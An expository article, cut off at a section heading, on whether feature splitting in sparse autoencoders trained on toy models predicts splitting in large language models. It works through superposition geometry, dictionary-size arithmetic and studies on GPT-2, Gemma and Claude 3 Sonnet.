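# Does feature splitting in toy models predict feature splitting in the sparse autoencoders of large language models?

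## Sparse autoencoders and what feature splitting means

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to rewrite another network's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers use it mostly on large language models, whose internal activity is a long list of unlabeled numbers. They hope the dictionary entries will supply the labels, with one entry active on legal text, for example, and another on apostrophes.

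The entries a sparse autoencoder learns depend on how many the researcher asks for. In a larger dictionary trained on the same activity, separate entries for algebra and geometry may replace one that covered mathematics in general. Researchers call this feature splitting. They see it both in language models and in networks with a handful of neurons, where a person can draw every direction on paper. The tiny networks are much easier to understand, but they are a guide to language models only if splitting has the same causes in both.

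### Activations, directions and superposition

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A layer in a small language model might produce 512 of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each list is a point in a 512-dimensional space called activation space.

Most of the 512 numbers do not have a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Single properties of the input match directions better than they match neurons. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers at once, and the further an activation lies along it, the more strongly some property of the input is present. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not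 any tool has found it.

If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, 512 dimensions would hold 512 features. Networks can do better by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in a model with a single weight matrix. Its inputs are synthetic. Each entry of a vector x stands for one feature, and is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model squeezes x into fewer dimensions and then tries to get it back:

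h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here h is the activation vector, each column of W is the direction of one feature, b is a bias, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with extra weight on features the experimenters marked as important.

A toy model can represent two features in one dimension with W = [1, −1]. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, the hidden value h is 0.8 and the two readouts are 0.8 and −0.8. ReLU sets the negative one to zero, so the model recovers its input exactly. If both features are active at 0.8, they cancel to give h = 0, and the model loses both. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only 0.25% of inputs, so sparse features can share a dimension with few errors.

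With two dimensions and five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the trained directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 leaks about 0.31 onto each neighbour, and the model's slightly negative bias reduces this leakage. Sharing dimensions no longer helps when features are always active. With five such features of unequal importance, the model keeps the two most important at right angles and drops the other three.

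Elhage and colleagues found that when a model is short of dimensions, it gives features that tend to occur together nearly parallel directions, and when it is shorter still, it merges them into one direction. So two nearly parallel directions may be two real features, and two properties that are separate in the data may be a single feature in the network. Such mergers make it harder to check a dictionary against the experimenter's list of features. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a dictionary that reproduces a merger can disagree with that list and still describe the network correctly.

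Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones.

### The sparse autoencoder

Nobody has a list of the features in a language model. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to estimate one from activations alone. It takes an activation vector a from a chosen layer and passes it through two steps:

z = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which turns the activation into a longer list of non-negative numbers z. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds an approximation â of the original activation. A *latent* is a position in z together with the matching column of W_dec. The number at that position is how active the latent is on this input, and the column is its direction. Many papers also call latents features, which is confusing here because it is disputed whether a given latent matches a feature of the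 network.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs to minimise

L = ‖a − â‖² + α(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

where m is the number of latents. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, charges for the total activity of the latents, and the researcher sets its price α. Researchers also fix the length of every decoder column at one. Otherwise training could shrink the latents' activity and lengthen their directions to match, which would avoid the penalty without making anything sparser.

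Notice what is missing from the loss. It measures how well a few latents rebuild the activation, and it contains no term for what the network does with that activation in later layers. (Some later designs add one.)

The L1 penalty shrinks every active latent, including those that should be large. TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty. They keep the k largest latents on each input, set the rest to zero, and train on reconstruction error, usually with an extra term to revive latents that have stopped firing.

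A sparse autoencoder's *dictionary size*, or width, is its number of latents, and its *L0* is the average number of latents active on one input. If a dictionary has 4,096 latents and three tokens activate 40, 50 and 60 of them, L0 is 50, about 1.2% of the dictionary. A dictionary of 131,072 latents could have the same L0 with only 0.04% of its latents active at a time. In a TopK autoencoder, the researcher sets L0 directly. With an L1 penalty, L0 is a result of training, and the researcher changes it by adjusting α.

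Those two widths come from Bricken and colleagues, who trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons. None of these widths is a count of the features in the layer. According to Shi and colleagues, the release notes for Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of sparse autoencoders, likewise state that training 30 million latents would not show that a model has 30 million features.

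### Splitting as an observation

In *feature splitting*, several more specific latents in a wide dictionary replace one latent in a narrower one. Bricken and colleagues were the first to report it in a language model. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) includes the standard illustration, in which "math" splits into "algebra" and "geometry", and also reports an observed case. In one autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B, one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with an uppercase "L", although a single "starts with L" latent could have covered both.

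Chanin and colleagues do not think this is necessarily a problem, since both latents are still easy to identify. The problem is clearer when the general latent disappears. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. Each of these may be easy to interpret, but the dictionary no longer has a latent for punctuation in general, which the language model might well use as a single category.

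*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised split that helps clarify what to measure. It replaces one latent with several that share its direction but divide its inputs between them. In the usual example of a mathematics latent that splits into algebra and geometry latents, the algebra latent would fire on algebra texts and the geometry latent on all other mathematics texts, each as strongly as the original latent did. The two new latents would have a cosine similarity of 1 (the value is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones), but they would never fire together.

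Each new latent's overlap with the old one depends on how the inputs divide. If algebra accounts for 36% of the old latent's squared activity and geometry for 64%, the new latents' co-activation scores with the old latent are 0.6 and 0.8, the square roots of those shares. Suvorikova and colleagues also prove that, in general, similarity of direction and similarity of firing can vary independently, even when reconstruction is perfect. A high cosine between two latents' directions is therefore not enough to establish that they have the same function.

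Splitting is common, but not every latent splits when a dictionary is widened. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained dictionaries of increasing width on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents at a width of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five wider dictionaries, which went up to a width of 131,072. This figure may not carry over to chatbots, which are a different kind of model.

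The word "splitting" can mislead because it suggests a change inside the network. The network's weights and activations are the same whichever dictionary a researcher fits. Researchers observe only that one dictionary has several similar latents where another has one, and this observation doesn't explain why.

### Genuine splitting and artefacts

In *genuine splitting*, the narrower latents match distinctions that the network represents and uses. Splitting is an *artefact of dictionary size* when it occurs because extra latents lower the training loss, even though the network makes no matching distinction.

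A larger dictionary can lower the loss even if its new latents separate activations that the model treats alike. Suppose activations of length one are divided evenly between two directions 40 degrees apart, and a TopK autoencoder may use one latent per input. If the dictionary has only one latent, its best direction is halfway between the two, 20 degrees from each activation, which leaves a squared error of about 0.12. With two latents the error is zero, and still only one latent is active per input. These errors are the same whether the two directions separate algebra from geometry or two accidental groups of activations that every later layer treats alike.

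*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) finds that as a dictionary widens, the best solution refines its categories until each ray of data (each direction in which any activation points) has its own latent. At that width, the number of latents reflects the variety of the data and the researcher's budget. Dorrell also argues that splitting probably doesn't show that networks fail to store general categories above specific ones, because dictionary learning breaks up hierarchies even when they exist. So if a general mathematics latent disappears in a wider dictionary, the network may still have a general mathematics feature.

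This does not make every split an artefact. A lower loss is compatible with both definitions, because latents that match real distinctions also improve reconstruction. The definitions differ on whether the network uses the distinction. Establishing that it does requires changing the activation along one latent's direction and checking whether the output changes as the supposed distinction predicts. Reading the distinction off the activations is weaker evidence because, as Shi and colleagues note, broad families of input properties can be read even from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

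### Which latents are the true features?

There are two standing hypotheses about what a split reflects in the network, if it reflects anything there.

One interpretation of feature splitting is that the finest latents are the network's true features. In this view, the network has separate algebra and geometry features, packed close together in superposition. A narrow dictionary covers both with one latent because it lacks room for two, and widening the dictionary reveals the separate features.

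The rival hypothesis is that the split latents are composites of more basic true features. The network might have a general mathematics feature, a feature for unknown quantities that is also active on physics and computer code, and a feature for shapes that is also active on architecture. An "algebra" latent would then combine mathematics and unknowns, and a "geometry" latent would combine mathematics and shapes. Training for sparsity favours such latents because one active latent replaces two, although each composite takes up another dictionary entry. On this view, splitting is an artefact of that training, and a wider dictionary can match the network's true features less closely.

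Split latents often have high cosine similarity, but this doesn't show whether they are closely packed indivisible features or composites that share an ingredient. Suppose mathematics, unknowns and shapes are three perpendicular directions of length one (m, u and s), and mathematics enters each composite with twice the strength of the other ingredient. The two composites are then 2m + u and 2m + s, and their cosine similarity is 4/5, or 0.8. Two indivisible features that the network stored about 37 degrees apart would have the same cosine similarity. A whole cluster of similar latents is also consistent with both explanations.

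The two hypotheses also don't cover every possibility. In each, the true features are at one level, but a network might have features at several. Peng and colleagues develop a theory in which general and specific features both exist, and a sufficiently wide dictionary with suitable sparsity recovers both. In some of their tests, general latents that had faded as the dictionary grew came back at larger widths.

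The labels "genuine" and "artefact" don't cover every case. A network could represent a distinction but never use it, which fits neither definition. Composites are also hard to classify, because their components may be real features even though the combination is not. A single split can also be mixed. Of five new latents, two might match distinctions that the network uses, while the other three divide up what is left.

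It is therefore more useful to ask what caused a given split. Four possible causes have some support in toy models, language models or both. First, the language model may already represent the finer features, and a wider dictionary has room to give each its own latent. Second, sparsity may lead to composition, in which one latent represents a frequent combination of features that could each have had their own. Third, general latents may develop gaps where more specific latents take over (absorption), or a narrow dictionary may have mixed correlated features that a wider one separates (hedging). Fourth, the latents may be dividing up noise or a feature manifold, which is a feature whose values fill a curve or surface. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) treats the manifold case as a problem of how many latents to allocate to each feature.

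## The three-neuron MNIST bottleneck and the argument from it to language models

MNIST is a standard dataset of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. A small network trained to classify these images can include a bottleneck, a layer of only three neurons that all information about the image must pass through before the final layer assigns it to one of the ten digits. The bottleneck represents each image as three numbers, or one point in three-dimensional space, so a person can plot the whole activation space and rotate it on a screen.

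To study splitting in this network, a researcher records the three neurons' activations for every image and trains increasingly large sparse autoencoders on them, with 10, 40 and then 160 latents. Each latent is an arrow from the origin, so a split would show up as, for example, four arrows pointing at the sevens where a smaller dictionary had one. A search of papers and forum posts found no original write-up of this experiment, so its value as evidence depends on its geometry and on related experiments.

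Two studies come closest to the three-neuron experiment. The essay *Playing with Vision Embeddings* shows a network learning to fit the ten digit classes into two dimensions, with each class in its own direction from the origin, but it trains no sparse autoencoder on that network. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on digit networks with hidden layers of 8 to 512 neurons. They were studying how networks resist images altered to fool them, and they used four latents per neuron throughout, so their digit results can't show what happens when a dictionary grows.

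### Dictionaries trained on the images themselves

Better-documented experiments train the dictionary directly on MNIST pixels, without a network. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) varied the dictionary size and the number of active latents together, and compared autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries used many latents per image, each a small fragment of a digit. As the dictionaries grew wider, they needed fewer latents per image, and the latents in the widest looked like nearly complete digits copied from the dataset. Dictionaries of intermediate width learned pen strokes that several digits could share. Ayonrinde and colleagues prefer the strokes because they give the shortest total description of the data.

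When latents for whole digits replace latents for strokes, the wider dictionary is combining parts into wholes. Feature splitting instead divides a general category, such as mathematics, into narrower ones, such as algebra. The two look alike because in both cases the latents become more specific as the dictionary widens. The experiment also changes width and sparsity at once, so width alone may not explain the change.

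The wide dictionary's latents became more specific even though there was no network between the images and the dictionary, and so no network features to find. The same trend in a language model's dictionary is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the language model has equally specific features.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) compared five autoencoder designs on the same images. With 1,000 latents and a target of ten active per image, four designs learned pen strokes, while the standard ReLU design learned whole digits. The way a design enforces sparsity can therefore determine whether its latents represent parts or wholes, even when the dataset and dictionary size are fixed.

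Costa and colleagues also widened the dictionaries while holding the number of active latents at ten. Four of the five designs stopped improving. These four are "shallow", meaning they encode an image in a single pass by comparing every latent with the whole image. If two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and the input lies exactly along one of them, the other still scores 0.8, even though the first accounts for the entire input. The fifth design, which kept improving, picks the best latent, subtracts its contribution and compares only the remainder with the dictionary. Costa and colleagues conclude that shallow designs implicitly assume nearly perpendicular latents and have trouble extracting correlated features. So the plateau probably reflects a limit of shallow encoders rather than a lack of further structure in the images.

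A three-neuron layer has room for only a few nearly perpendicular latents. Forty latents spread evenly over a sphere are about 35 degrees from their nearest neighbours, a cosine of about 0.8. A shallow autoencoder may handle latents this close together badly unless only one can be active per input. The calculation below assumes this restriction.

### How much a wider dictionary gains in three dimensions

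Suppose the three-neuron layer contained no features, and its activations were unit vectors spread evenly over a sphere. Suppose also that the autoencoder may use one latent per input. If the angle between an activation and its latent is θ, the best reconstruction has a squared error of 1 − cos²θ.

With K evenly spaced latents, each one serves 1/K of the sphere. Treat its region as a circular cap. A cap of that area runs from cos θ = 1 at its centre to cos θ = 1 − 2/K at its edge, and on a sphere cos θ takes every value in that range equally often. The average of 1 − cos²θ over the range is

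error = 2/K − 4/(3K²)

This gives an error of about 0.187 for 10 latents, 0.049 for 40 and 0.012 for 160. (Circular caps can't cover a sphere without gaps or overlaps, so the true errors are slightly higher.) Quadrupling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter. Splitting therefore reduces the error in three dimensions even when the data has no structure to find.

An L1 penalty creates a similar incentive in a different way. Six latents, one for each direction along the three axes, reconstruct every point exactly. For an activation of length one, their total activity averages 1.5. A single latent pointing in the activation's direction would need an activity of only 1, so a very wide dictionary could reduce the penalty by a third without improving the reconstruction.

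A trained network will gather each class of digit into a cluster. Suppose there are ten clusters, each filling a cap that reaches 10 degrees from its centre. Increasing the number of latents from ten to forty then reduces the error from about 0.015 to about 0.004. The proportional reduction is the same as on the featureless sphere, but the absolute reduction is only 0.011, compared with 0.138. If the clusters are tight, a plot of error against dictionary size should bend sharply at ten latents.

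That bend can be hard to see. An informal demonstration with clustered points in the plane encoded each point by its distances from 100 reference points and trained autoencoders with one active latent per input. On an easy dataset of five clusters, the loss levelled off at five latents, the correct number. On three harder datasets, with 5 to 18 clusters, the loss curve showed no notable change at the correct number. All the clusters were visible by eye, so a smooth loss curve is poor evidence that activations lack distinct groups.

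### The argument in four premises

The case for learning about language models from the three-neuron network needs four premises:

1. A dictionary trained on the three-neuron layer splits as it grows.
2. A known cause makes it split.
3. That cause is also present in language models.
4. The greater scale of language models does not cancel it.

If all four are true, at least some splitting in language models has the same cause as splitting in the toy model, but the argument doesn't show that all of it does.

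Whether the toy dictionary splits depends partly on the definition. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) requires the narrower latents to barely overlap and to together cover roughly the same inputs as the broad latent. The toy meets the first condition by design, because only one latent is active per input and so latents can never overlap, whatever the data. The second condition is harder to meet. On a featureless sphere, a larger dictionary moves every latent, and the new regions cross the old borders, so 40 latents only loosely subdivide the regions of the original 10.

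Other toys stop splitting. Bereska and colleagues trained a network with 64 hidden neurons on three tasks, each of which asks whether an odd or even number of four chosen bits are on. They then fitted dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents. To count latents, they took each one's share p of the dictionary's total activity and computed the effective number

F = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Two equally active latents count as 2, while two with 99% and 1% of the activity count as only 1.06. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, the effective number levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a coefficient of 0.01 it kept growing, which Bereska and colleagues interpret as splitting. The plateau isn't conclusive, because a dictionary could keep adding rare latents that hardly affect the count. Still, this small network doesn't show the unlimited subdivision that featureless data would favour.

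The cause of splitting in the digit network is also less certain than the sphere calculation suggests. Latents after the tenth need not be artefacts, even though the network only has to tell ten digits apart, because an activation's position within a cluster can affect the output. For example, a four that lies towards the nines gets a higher probability of being a nine. If a "four" latent splits into clear fours and nine-like fours, the new latents follow a distinction that the final layer uses. A split between upright and slanted fours might follow a distinction that the final layer ignores, but the two splits can look the same on a plot of the latents.

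*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) links a toy model to a language model better, because it starts from an effect in the language model. When the language model completed sentences that mention two people, one of its attention heads (components that move information between tokens) carried a two-valued attribute, the order of the names. Sparse autoencoders repeatedly split this attribute into ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small, mostly separate subset of the examples, and the subsets had no clear meaning. A simple toy model could reproduce this splitting at any strength of L1 penalty, even with unlimited data.

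So a sparsity penalty can be enough to split a single two-valued property, and language-model dictionaries contain splits of this kind. This is good support for the claim that splitting has the same cause in toy models and language models. But retraining with different random seeds or different data produced latents that were more alike than chance would explain, so something in the activations also influences where the splits fall. The paper also acknowledges that the two-valued property may not belong to the best sparse description of what the model computes.

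### Does scale cancel the effect?

The sphere calculation gives a very different result in hundreds of dimensions. For featureless data in d dimensions, the best of K directions explains roughly 2 ln K / d of the variance. GPT-2 Small, a language model that researchers often use for this work, has 768 dimensions. With one active latent, a dictionary of 98,304 latents would explain about 3% of the variance in such data, and doubling the dictionary would add less than 0.2 percentage points. Doubling the dictionary halves the error in three dimensions, but halving it in 768 dimensions would take about 2³⁸³ times as many latents. A commenter on *Do Sparse Autoencoders Find True Features* similarly argues that splitting features as far as possible would need exponentially many latents.

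The number of latents per dimension does not reflect this difference. Ayonrinde and colleagues describe a public autoencoder for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, or about 33 per dimension, and a three-neuron dictionary with 100 latents has the same ratio. The last column of the table shows how much of the variance one latent could explain if the data were featureless.

| Data | Dimensions | Latents | Latents per dimension | Active per input | Explained by one latent, if featureless |
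|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-neuron layer (hypothetical) | 3 | 100 | 33 | 1 | 98% |
| MNIST pixels, Costa and colleagues | 784 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 10 | 1.8% |
| GPT-2 layer 8, Ayonrinde and colleagues | 768 | 25,000 | 33 | 65 | 2.6% |

A dictionary can therefore be equally "overcomplete" by the usual ratio and have almost none of the geometric incentive to split.

This objection is weaker than it seems because the GPT-2 autoencoder has about 65 latents active on each token, and their contributions add up. If each active latent removed 2.6% of the error left by the previous ones, 65 of them would explain about 82% of featureless data. Doubling the dictionary would raise this to about 84%. These figures are overestimates, because the best latents for an input are soon used up, but they suggest that doubling the dictionary could add up to about two percentage points, ten times the single-latent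 figure.

The other complication is that each latent covers only part of the space. An apostrophe latent, for example, only needs to capture how apostrophe activations differ from each other. If those activations vary in m independent ways and several latents already share them, doubling the number of those latents multiplies the remaining error by about 2^(−2/m). This cuts the error by half if m is 2, as it is on the surface of the sphere, by 13% if m is 10, and by 1.4% if m is 100.

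The premise that scale doesn't cancel the effect therefore depends on m, the number of directions in which activations vary within a patch, and the size of the layer doesn't determine m. A language model with 768 dimensions could contain many patches where activations vary in only two or three directions, and there the three-neuron arithmetic would apply almost unchanged. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* shows groups of latents covering curved shapes of this kind in synthetic data. If variation within a patch is instead spread over a hundred directions, geometry would predict little splitting, and frequent splits would need another explanation.

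The number of features differs too. A digit network with 160 latents has sixteen for each class, so most of them can't represent a class of their own. Nobody knows whether the largest language-model dictionaries have more latents than the model has features. If they have fewer, a wider dictionary can reveal real features that had no latent before. The toy model always had enough latents, so its splits are weak evidence of how often that happens.

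The evidence on how sparsity affects splitting is mixed. Chanin and colleagues measured splitting in Gemma Scope with classifiers limited to a few latents. They counted the "starts with L" latent as split if two latents together predicted that a token starts with "L" much better than either one alone. Splitting was more common in dictionaries with fewer active latents, which would make it most likely in the three-neuron toy, where only one latent is active. Yet in Bereska and colleagues' toy network, the count grew without limit under the weakest penalty, which ordinarily leaves more latents active.

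The two groups may have measured different things. A weak penalty lets redundant latents fire together, which raises the effective count even if no category has split, while Chanin and colleagues tested whether a category needs several latents. Until someone applies the same measure to both kinds of model, the toy results can't reliably predict even whether sparsity increases or reduces splitting in a language model.

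### An early attempt to read a language model through a toy

In 2022, researchers at the AI company Conjecture tried to apply results from a toy model directly to a language model. They built synthetic activations from known features, trained sparse autoencoders on them, and looked for signs of the correct dictionary size that could be detected without knowing the features. They then looked for the same signs in a small language model.

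The toy setup resembled a language model much more than the three-neuron bottleneck does. According to *Explaining Taking Features Out of Superposition*, a guide to the report, the setup had 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. Each dictionary's score was the average cosine similarity between each true feature and the latent most similar to it.

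With a suitable L1 penalty, dictionaries with one to eight times as many latents as features recovered the features almost completely. This is strong evidence against the idea that every toy dictionary splits when it has spare latents. In the largest dictionaries under a strong penalty, many spare latents stopped firing. But the score uses only the best match for each feature, so it would not detect several redundant latents alongside an accurate one, a weakness the report acknowledges.

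Three signs marked the correct settings in the toy model. Latents began to die once the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong. The loss hardly changed over a range of penalties. Agreement between a dictionary and larger ones peaked when the smaller dictionary had as many latents as there were features.

The language model had six layers and 31 million parameters, and its plots differed from the toy model's. In the layer the report presents as typical, no latents died even in the largest dictionaries. The loss had no clear peaks to indicate the right dictionary size, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different latents. The researchers concluded that the plots were too different for them to identify which settings, if any, had recovered the language model's features.

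Their possible explanations included dictionaries that were still too small, unfinished training, background noise, and too little superposition in the toy. They also suggested that a feature in a language model might be spread over a range of directions rather than having just one. This possibility matters most for splitting, because extra latents can divide up a spread-out feature, as they do with the sphere. Each feature in the toy had one exact direction, so the toy could not have shown this kind of splitting.

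The mismatch is weaker evidence than it first appeared. Lee Sharkey, who worked on the report, later commented that he strongly suspected the language-model autoencoders were undertrained. He also regretted dividing the L1 penalty by the number of latents. With that division, doubling the dictionary size halves the penalty on each unit of activity, so the wider dictionaries trained under a weaker penalty. Given what Bereska and colleagues saw with weak penalties, this may have contributed to feature splitting in the wide dictionaries, although nobody seems to have tested that explanation on the original runs.

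Sharkey added that sparse autoencoders probably learn features that are too granular, and that the directions they find don't necessarily match the categories the network uses. The report's failure therefore can't settle whether toy models are a good guide. It does show that a toy model can share superposition, sparse features and correlations with a language model and still lead to wrong expectations about how dictionaries change with size.

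### Whether, how and how much

Predicting that splitting will occur is the easy part, because splitting requires only activations that vary around each latent's direction and a loss that rewards covering that variation. Language-model activations almost certainly vary in this way, since no two contexts are alike. The toy model illustrates the prediction clearly, but even without it, a lack of splitting would be surprising.

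The form of splitting is much harder to predict. On a featureless sphere, no latent is special, so growing a dictionary from 10 latents to 160 shrinks every latent's region to about a sixteenth of its former size. No general latent remains alongside the specific ones.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a different pattern in dictionaries for text-embedding models. In dictionaries of three sizes trained on astrophysics texts, a general latent for periodicity persisted while more specific latents appeared around it. Another latent recurred at every size without splitting, and its cosine similarities across sizes were above 0.98. In a third group, the nearest neighbours across sizes showed no meaningful split.

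Recurrence of this kind would mean little in the three-neuron network. With 160 latents on a sphere, nearly every direction lies within roughly 9 degrees of some latent, so almost any latent from a smaller dictionary will have a match with a cosine near 0.98. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 98,304 random directions to a given latent would have a cosine of only about 0.17. In the embedding dictionaries with 16 active latents per text, more than 1,100 latents recurred across all three sizes with cosines above 0.95. Chance can't plausibly explain that many matches, so something in the activations must determine those latents' directions. Peng and colleagues' finding that about 70% of latents kept a match at every larger width supports the same conclusion.

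The toy models differ in how much splitting they encourage. On the sphere, the dictionary benefits from splitting at every size, while on Conjecture's synthetic features it had little to gain from further splitting once it had found them. Which case a language model resembles depends on how much its activations vary around each latent and in how many independent ways. A researcher would have to measure both in the language model, because the three-neuron network fixes the number of independent ways at two before training begins.

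## Finer features that the language model already holds

The simplest explanation of splitting is that the language model already has the finer features and a narrow dictionary has too few latents to separate them. For example, the model might have several features for periods, one for each kind of text.

Bricken and colleagues proposed this explanation when they first reported splitting. They conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters because similar features have similar effects on the output. For example, after a period, a language model should usually predict a space and a capital letter, whatever the text is about, so features for periods in different kinds of text would need to produce much the same neuron activity.

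The synthetic networks of Elhage and colleagues lack this pressure towards clusters because they learn to reproduce their inputs, which gives every feature its own output. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the toy theory of superposition was missing an important part of the problem. The three-neuron digit network is more realistic in this one respect. Slanted and upright sevens require the same answer, so training favours putting them close together. But that network has only ten possible answers, while a language model has tens of thousands of possible output tokens.

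### What a wider dictionary should add

Take the earlier case of two directions 40 degrees apart, and call them features A and B. The latent they share leaves a squared error of about 0.12 each time one of them is active at strength one. Feature C is perpendicular to both and has no latent, so it adds an error of 1 each time it is active. If the dictionary gains one latent, separating A from B lowers the total error more than covering C does only if A and B together occur at least 8.5 times as often as C. (This ignores the sparsity penalty.)

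A growing dictionary should therefore split common categories while it still lacks latents for rarer features. Some new latents should point in roughly the same direction as an older latent and divide its inputs between them. Others should have no counterpart in the smaller dictionary. If the model uses the finer features, the split latents should also differ in their effects on the output, and splitting should stop once every feature has a latent.

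The best evidence for this view would be that the split features affect the output differently, or that splitting eventually stops, because arbitrary splits would also produce the other signs.

### Base64 and "the" in mathematical prose

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model and analysed its 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents. One of their main examples is base64, which encodes binary data as a string that looks like random letters and digits. The smallest dictionary has one base64 latent, which seems to fire on every token of such strings. The middle dictionary has three, and the largest has many more.

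Of the three latents in the middle dictionary, one responds more strongly to letters and another to digits. The third followed no obvious rule at first, but it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. This led the researchers to decode the strings that activated each latent most. Only the third latent's strings contained ordinary ASCII text.

The digit latent is the best evidence that the model uses one of these distinctions. It predicts largely the same next tokens as the letter latent, but gives much less weight to tokens made of digits. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It usually joins two neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit token is unlikely to follow another. Distinguishing digits from letters therefore helps the model predict the next token, even in a random string.

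The other main example is a latent in the smallest dictionary that fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose and raises the probability of general mathematical words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". In the largest dictionary, the versions of this latent are more specialised. The machine-learning version raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", the abstract algebra version raises that of "quotient" and "subgroup", and the version for gravitation and field theory raises that of "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

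To find these relatives, the researchers started from three latents for technical text in the smallest dictionary and searched the larger ones for latents that fired on the same tokens. For each pair, they calculated the cosine similarity of the two latents' activations twice, first on only the tokens where one latent fired and then on only those where the other did, and kept the higher score. A narrow latent can therefore match a broad one even if it covers only a small part of the broad one's inputs. They linked pairs that scored above about 0.4, a threshold they chose to keep the diagram readable but still show plenty of splitting.

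The examples therefore show that latents can split along meaningful lines, but not how often they do. The diagram also wasn't a tree, because latents from the smaller dictionaries both split and merged to form the more specific ones. Mergers are hard to explain if each broad latent simply covers its own cluster of finer features.

Small dictionaries contain latents that fire on every instance of a single token, such as "P" at the start of a word. It would be odd for the network to use these neurons for such a feature, since it could learn which tokens tend to follow "P" without them. In larger dictionaries, the researchers found many "P" latents for different contexts, with different effects on the output. This is more direct evidence for the finer features because they better explain what the neurons contribute, although the researchers found these latents by manual inspection.

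Bricken and colleagues also trained a second language model from a different random starting point and fitted a dictionary of 4,096 latents to it. The activations of a typical latent in the first dictionary correlated at 0.72 with those of its closest match in the second, compared with 0.46 for the models' neurons. This makes it less likely that the latents are accidents of one training run. But both models learned from the same text, and dictionaries trained on MNIST pixels show that data alone can produce specific latents.

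### Rare concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial language model from Anthropic. A San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary splits into two in the 4-million-latent dictionary and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also have a group of earthquake latents in the same region of activation space, with no counterpart in the smallest. Both kinds of new latent that the calculation predicts therefore appear in this region.

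The researchers also studied which concepts get a latent of their own. Chemical elements that appear often in the training text almost always had one in the researchers' dictionaries, while elements that are rare or absent in the text did not. They found a similar pattern for cities, animals and foods. In each of these categories they tested 100 to 200 concepts with unambiguous one-word names, so that they could estimate a concept's frequency by counting the word.

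A simple rule described all three dictionaries. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents that ever fire. In the largest dictionary, about 12 million latents ever fire, so a concept had an even chance if it appeared slightly less than once per 12 million tokens. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion such latents to have an even chance of including one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

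The rule fits the idea that narrow dictionaries leave out rare features. However, it depends only on how often a word appears and how many working latents the dictionary has, not on the model itself. A dictionary that divided up the data without regard to the model's features might therefore follow a similar rule. Templeton and colleagues also note that they trained the dictionaries on text very similar to the model's training text. They therefore couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency mattered because it affected what the model learned or because it affected the dictionary's training.

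Claude 3 Sonnet's knowledge of London's boroughs provides evidence that doesn't depend on the dictionary. When asked, the model could list every borough and name streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary. The model can therefore distinguish boroughs for which the dictionary has no latent. These boroughs may not each have their own feature, because several broader features could together identify a borough. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City.

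Lack of room also doesn't fully explain the missing boroughs. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary, some 22 million, never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. A dictionary can therefore separate fewer features than its nominal width suggests. The largest has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many working ones. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of latents that never fire.

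### Moving latents between dictionaries

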